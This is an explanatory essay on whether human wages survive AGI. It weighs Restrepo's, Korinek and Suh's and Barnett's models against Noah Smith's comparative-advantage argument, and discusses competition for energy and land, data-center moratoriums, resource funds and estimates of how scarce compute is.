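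Another objection is that the zone would need inputs besides people. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, and Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources. He replies that the total of wages and income from those resources would still rise, but this helps only workers who own some of the resources. Benzell worries that AI would use up what people need before they could start. He adds that investors might stop building tools for human workers because AI offers a better return.

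The proof, even if it holds, compares a world with AGI to a world with no automation. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from full automation. They cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

Suppose the two-task economy builds 4,000 units of compute while AI can still do only task 1. Output is 632, and people earn 3.2 each because only they can do task 2. When AI becomes able to do task 2 as well, output rises to 1,100 and the wage falls to 1. That is still twice the wage without AI, consistent with Restrepo's result, but workers have lost more than two thirds of their pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would still raise average wages today, but that doesn't rule out a similar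 fall later.

Restrepo describes this drop himself. He distinguishes a transition limited by compute from one limited by algorithms. If compute is scarce, AI takes over each task gradually and total wages rise throughout, though workers in a particular occupation can lose pay while they move to other work. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, a skill can command a high premium until AI masters the last task that requires it, and then the premium disappears at once. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse has a similar cause.

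Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the second kind of transition, citing construction workers on data center projects, who earn about 32% more than those on other sites. But a building boom would raise their pay even if AI hadn't automated any work.

Despite his doubts about the proof, Benzell thinks there is about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. He also thinks the labor share is more than 90% likely to fall very far, perhaps to between 5% and 20%.

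Because most income would go to the owners of compute, Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. He doesn't cite Smith, and Smith's 2026 repost doesn't mention him. In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* (2026), Smith also based his optimism on redistribution. He said he was "pretty uncertain" about employment, but expected society to find ways of giving everyone a good life as long as people keep control of what AI produces.

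## Competition for energy and land, and Smith's case for limiting data centers

Restrepo's proof that total wages never fall below their level before AI assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. But people also need food, housing and heat, which require land and energy that the owners of AI may also want. Even without AI, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to pay for these necessities. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, though each has a comparative advantage in something.

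### What happened to horses

Smith illustrates this danger with horses in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He explains that horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and once motor vehicles arrived, that land and time earned more in other uses. Food wasn't the main reason for their decline, since calories became cheaper. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

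Smith fears that AI's owners could similarly bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford fuel, electricity or even food. He points to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. He doubts that governments would let people starve, and expects them to tax AI's owners or limit how much energy AI can use.

There are good reasons to think people would do better than horses. They can learn new work, as farmers did when they learned to drive tractors. AI's lead over people also varies a lot from task to task, which leaves more room for the two to specialize. And people own the machines, so they can spend the proceeds on one another's services. All of this makes a worker's hour more valuable, but it doesn't limit the price of food and rent. If her pay doubles while food and rent become five times as expensive, she may be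 unable to live on it.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AGI as an enormous addition to the supply of labor. Wages would hold up if investors could expand every other input at the same pace, but they can't expand land. Each extra worker, human or artificial, then has less land to work with and adds less to output.

Barnett notes that the same process kept most people near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because people starved and labor became scarcer. AGI would remove this floor, because machines can keep working as long as the value of their output covers their energy costs. An AI that never tires could also produce more than a person with the same amount of energy.

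Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

He didn't derive those odds from his model, and physical limits 30,000 years away are little help in predicting the next 20 years. A wage crash within 20 years would more likely come from the other bottleneck he describes, in which AI systems multiply much faster than the factories, roads and railroads they need to be productive.

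Barnett predicts low wages but not starvation, since people could also live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse. But someone whose only income is a wage would need help from others.

### How a fixed resource affects wages

Korinek and Suh extend their model in a way that shows how large the effect could be. They add a fixed input, M, such as land or minerals. Once labor is no longer scarcer than capital, output is

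Y = A (K + L)^α M^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital and labor together. The wage, w, and the price of the fixed resource, which we can call P, are

w = αY / (K + L) and P = (1−α)Y / M

In their simulation, α is 0.9, so owners of the fixed resource receive 10% of all income. The table shows the effect of adding machines while general productivity, A, stays the same. Each column starts at 1.

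| Capital plus labor | Output | Wage | Price of the fixed resource | Amount of it that an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.63 | 63 | 1/100 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 | 501 | 1/1,000 |

A tenfold increase in capital plus labor cuts the wage by only 21% but makes the fixed resource about eight times as expensive. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and spends $20 of it on the land and energy that go into her food, housing and heating. After the increase she earns $79, and the same land and energy cost $159. She can no longer afford the food, housing and heating that keep her alive, though she can still buy many things that take little land or energy to make.

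General technological progress doesn't solve this problem. If A rose by 26%, the wage would return to 1, but the price of the fixed resource would also rise by 26%, so an hour's wage would still buy only a tenth as much of it. The worker needs technology that lets her live on less of the resource, such as higher crop yields or better insulation.

The fixed resource also lowers wages in the long run. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever without a fixed resource. With one, they peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after about 25. People then keep adding machines until the return just covers depreciation and compensates them for delaying consumption. Since a worker earns the same as a machine, her wage falls with that return. With the values from their main simulations, the wage ends up at 0.14, compared with 0.5 after the wage collapse in the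 model without a fixed resource.

Smith worries about energy, but Korinek and Suh count power plants as capital and treat only inputs like sunlight, land and minerals as fixed in supply. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of energy and land. An electricity shortage could therefore raise bills for years, then ease as utilities build more capacity. For people to be displaced as horses were, either that construction has to stay too slow or the economy has to grow until it reaches limits that more construction can't raise.

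### Newman's question about chip factories

In the 2024 post, Smith gives a reason to think AI might never use that much energy. Under Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that bottlenecks specific to making compute explain the rising cost. If those bottlenecks keep compute scarce, AI can't absorb all the energy, and workers might do well without government help.

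In his emails to Smith, Newman imagined a ruler of the planet who cared only about material wealth, and asked why that ruler wouldn't use every resource to build more chip factories. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, a field could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction. Newman accepted that compute is limited at any given moment. In Smith's example, a doctor keeps her job because compute has better uses than medicine. But Newman was asking whether the food, land and electricity that keep her alive might also have a better use in making more compute.

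Newman also didn't see how Rock's Law helped, because the world can keep building factories even if each one costs more, and companies can build more of the previous generation if the next becomes too expensive. Smith replied, "Yep."

He was right to concede this. Rock's Law describes the cost of a factory, not the cost of compute. Under Moore's Law, the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years. A new factory that made as many chips as one built four years earlier would therefore cost twice as much but produce four times as much compute.

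Smith said he didn't know whether owners would turn ever more energy into compute, because that depends on technology. He compared Newman's ruler to a textbook case in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome efficient, because nobody else can gain unless the owner gives something up. Smith's answer was that governments could limit the energy that goes to data centers, or nationalize natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska does with its Permanent Fund.

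By the end of the exchange, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the logic. People will have plenty of work if a natural limit or a law restricts how many AIs the world can build and run. If society shares the wealth instead, people may not find jobs but won't need them. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become destitute. Smith added that this would also require AI to replace human skills across the board. Newman said he didn't expect a serious natural limit.

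This is a big change from the original post, where the argument required only that compute be finite at any given time. It now requires a lasting limit, which governments would have to impose if no natural one exists. The agreement also covers only how much work there would be, not what it would pay.

### Smith's 2026 position and Sanders's bill

Smith puts this danger first in his repost, which was online by 12 May 2026. In 2024 he called it an open question whether governments would need to step in at all. In the new introduction, he says readers can see the post as advocating "some sort of limitation on data centers", though perhaps not the "hard cap" he attributes to Senator Bernie Sanders.

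Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, though existing ones could keep running. The freeze would last until Congress explicitly ended it and passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's gains with workers, and keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The bill is stricter than Smith's idea in the short run, but it sets no permanent ceiling on compute or energy, so it could eventually allow far more data centers than a lasting limit would.

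Later in 2026, Smith opposed immediate bans in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. He still thinks limiting AI's physical resources would be good in the long run, but argues that if construction stopped now, the U.S. would lose its main source of growth and people would lose jobs and retirement savings. He also writes that competition for resources was "the real point" of his 2024 post. That description is generous, since the post mostly explains comparative advantage and tells technologists to worry less about human obsolescence. But he now asks directly how well people's jobs would pay, and says that if they don't pay enough for a decent life, it is "still game over for humanity".

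Public opinion has turned against data centers faster than Smith would like. He cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, and notes that New York paused construction in July and Texas soon after. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), counted more than 100 local moratoriums by March. On 17 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, a group of current and incoming House members called for a vote in favor of the national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026).

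### Whether a limit would help workers

A limit on energy use holds down people's living costs, whereas a limit on compute is supposed to keep their wages up. The two therefore affect workers differently, although Smith writes in the repost that limits on compute and limits on energy and land "boil down to the same thing".

There is already some evidence that data centers raise people's costs. According to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, power supply costs in the PJM grid region, which covers 13 states and 65 million people, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, or about $120 per person. A limit on data centers would have helped there, at least until utilities could build more power plants. Water use is a weaker reason for a limit because, as Smith points out, data centers recycle most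 of the water they use.

The effect on pay is much less certain. In Restrepo's model, if compute holds back automation, limiting it would also hold down total wages. If a government had limited the two-task economy to 225 units of compute, AI would be more expensive, and an employer would pay a worker up to 1.33 instead of using it. But the worker would earn only 0.75, instead of the 1 she would earn with more compute, because her work would have less machine output to complement. A limit anywhere above 400 units would reduce output without changing the wage.

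Korinek and Suh's model can lead to the opposite conclusion. If a breakthrough leaves no tasks that only people can do, an immediate freeze would keep the wage at 3.3 instead of letting it fall to 1, but if a fifth of tasks remain human-only, the same freeze would prevent the wage from eventually reaching 10.6. A government would need to know which case it was in, and would have to decide before changes in wages made that clear.

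A limit would also be hard to make effective. AI could keep growing under a cap on electricity, because better chips and algorithms get more work out of each kilowatt-hour. Smith also notes that AI works equally well wherever the data centers are. An American limit would protect American electricity customers, but American workers would still compete with AI that runs abroad. Sanders's bill tries to address this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, which would work only if those countries couldn't get chips elsewhere.

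Smith's other proposal, the resource fund, works better in Korinek and Suh's model. After the tenfold increase in capital plus labor, output is 7.9 times as large, and the fixed resource earns 10% of it. If a fund divided this money equally, each person would get 79% of what the average person used to earn from all sources. The payments would also rise with the price of the resource, so unlike wages, they would always buy the same amount of it. Nearly all of the other 90% of income would still go to whoever owned the machines, so the model contradicts Smith's claim to Newman that such a fund would have the same long-run result as collective ownership of AI. But the fund would keep people from being priced out of the resource, as horses were, without stopping anyone from building data centers.

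### How scarce compute is now

For now, compute is scarce compared with human labor. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using the most advanced models. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. But with efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents.

The supply of computing capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The record size for a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the number of advanced agents grew 2.5-fold a year after 2027, it would pass the number of human workers in three to five years.

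But that growth may not continue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state's. If it were 30 gigawatts and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 3,000 gigawatts in five years, close to the average output of all the world's power plants today. Either chips must become far more efficient or growth must slow. Money could also run short. In June 2026, Epoch projected that investment by five of the largest cloud companies would, within months, exceed the cash from their operations, so they would need to borrow or raise more money to keep expanding.

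Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips will improve fast enough. Microprocessor performance rose by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Those figures are old and don't cover the specialized chips that run AI. Specialized chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, twice as much computing would cost twice as much, and companies might stop adding compute before it became cheap enough to replace most people.

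So far, better algorithms have more than made up for slower improvement in chips. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed another 45-fold gain. They expect algorithms to reach theoretical limits eventually, but don't say when.

Both sides would expect fast growth from such a small base. If compute is going to level off at a few hundred million agents, as Smith's natural limit might require, its early growth could look the same as if it were going to reach many billions. The amount of compute also doesn't show the value of the last unit, which depends on how quickly people find new uses for compute.

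Prices are more informative, because what a worker can earn depends on the cost of replacing her. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of math, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that AI could do for $100 an hour would cost about $8 a year later and 60 cents the year after. The falling cost supports the critics' case for work AI can already do, but these tests leave out physical jobs, and most jobs include tasks that are harder to measure. In Restrepo's model, the amount of compute needed to replace a person eventually stops falling. Nobody can tell from today's prices whether that compute will then cost more or less than a person needs to live on.
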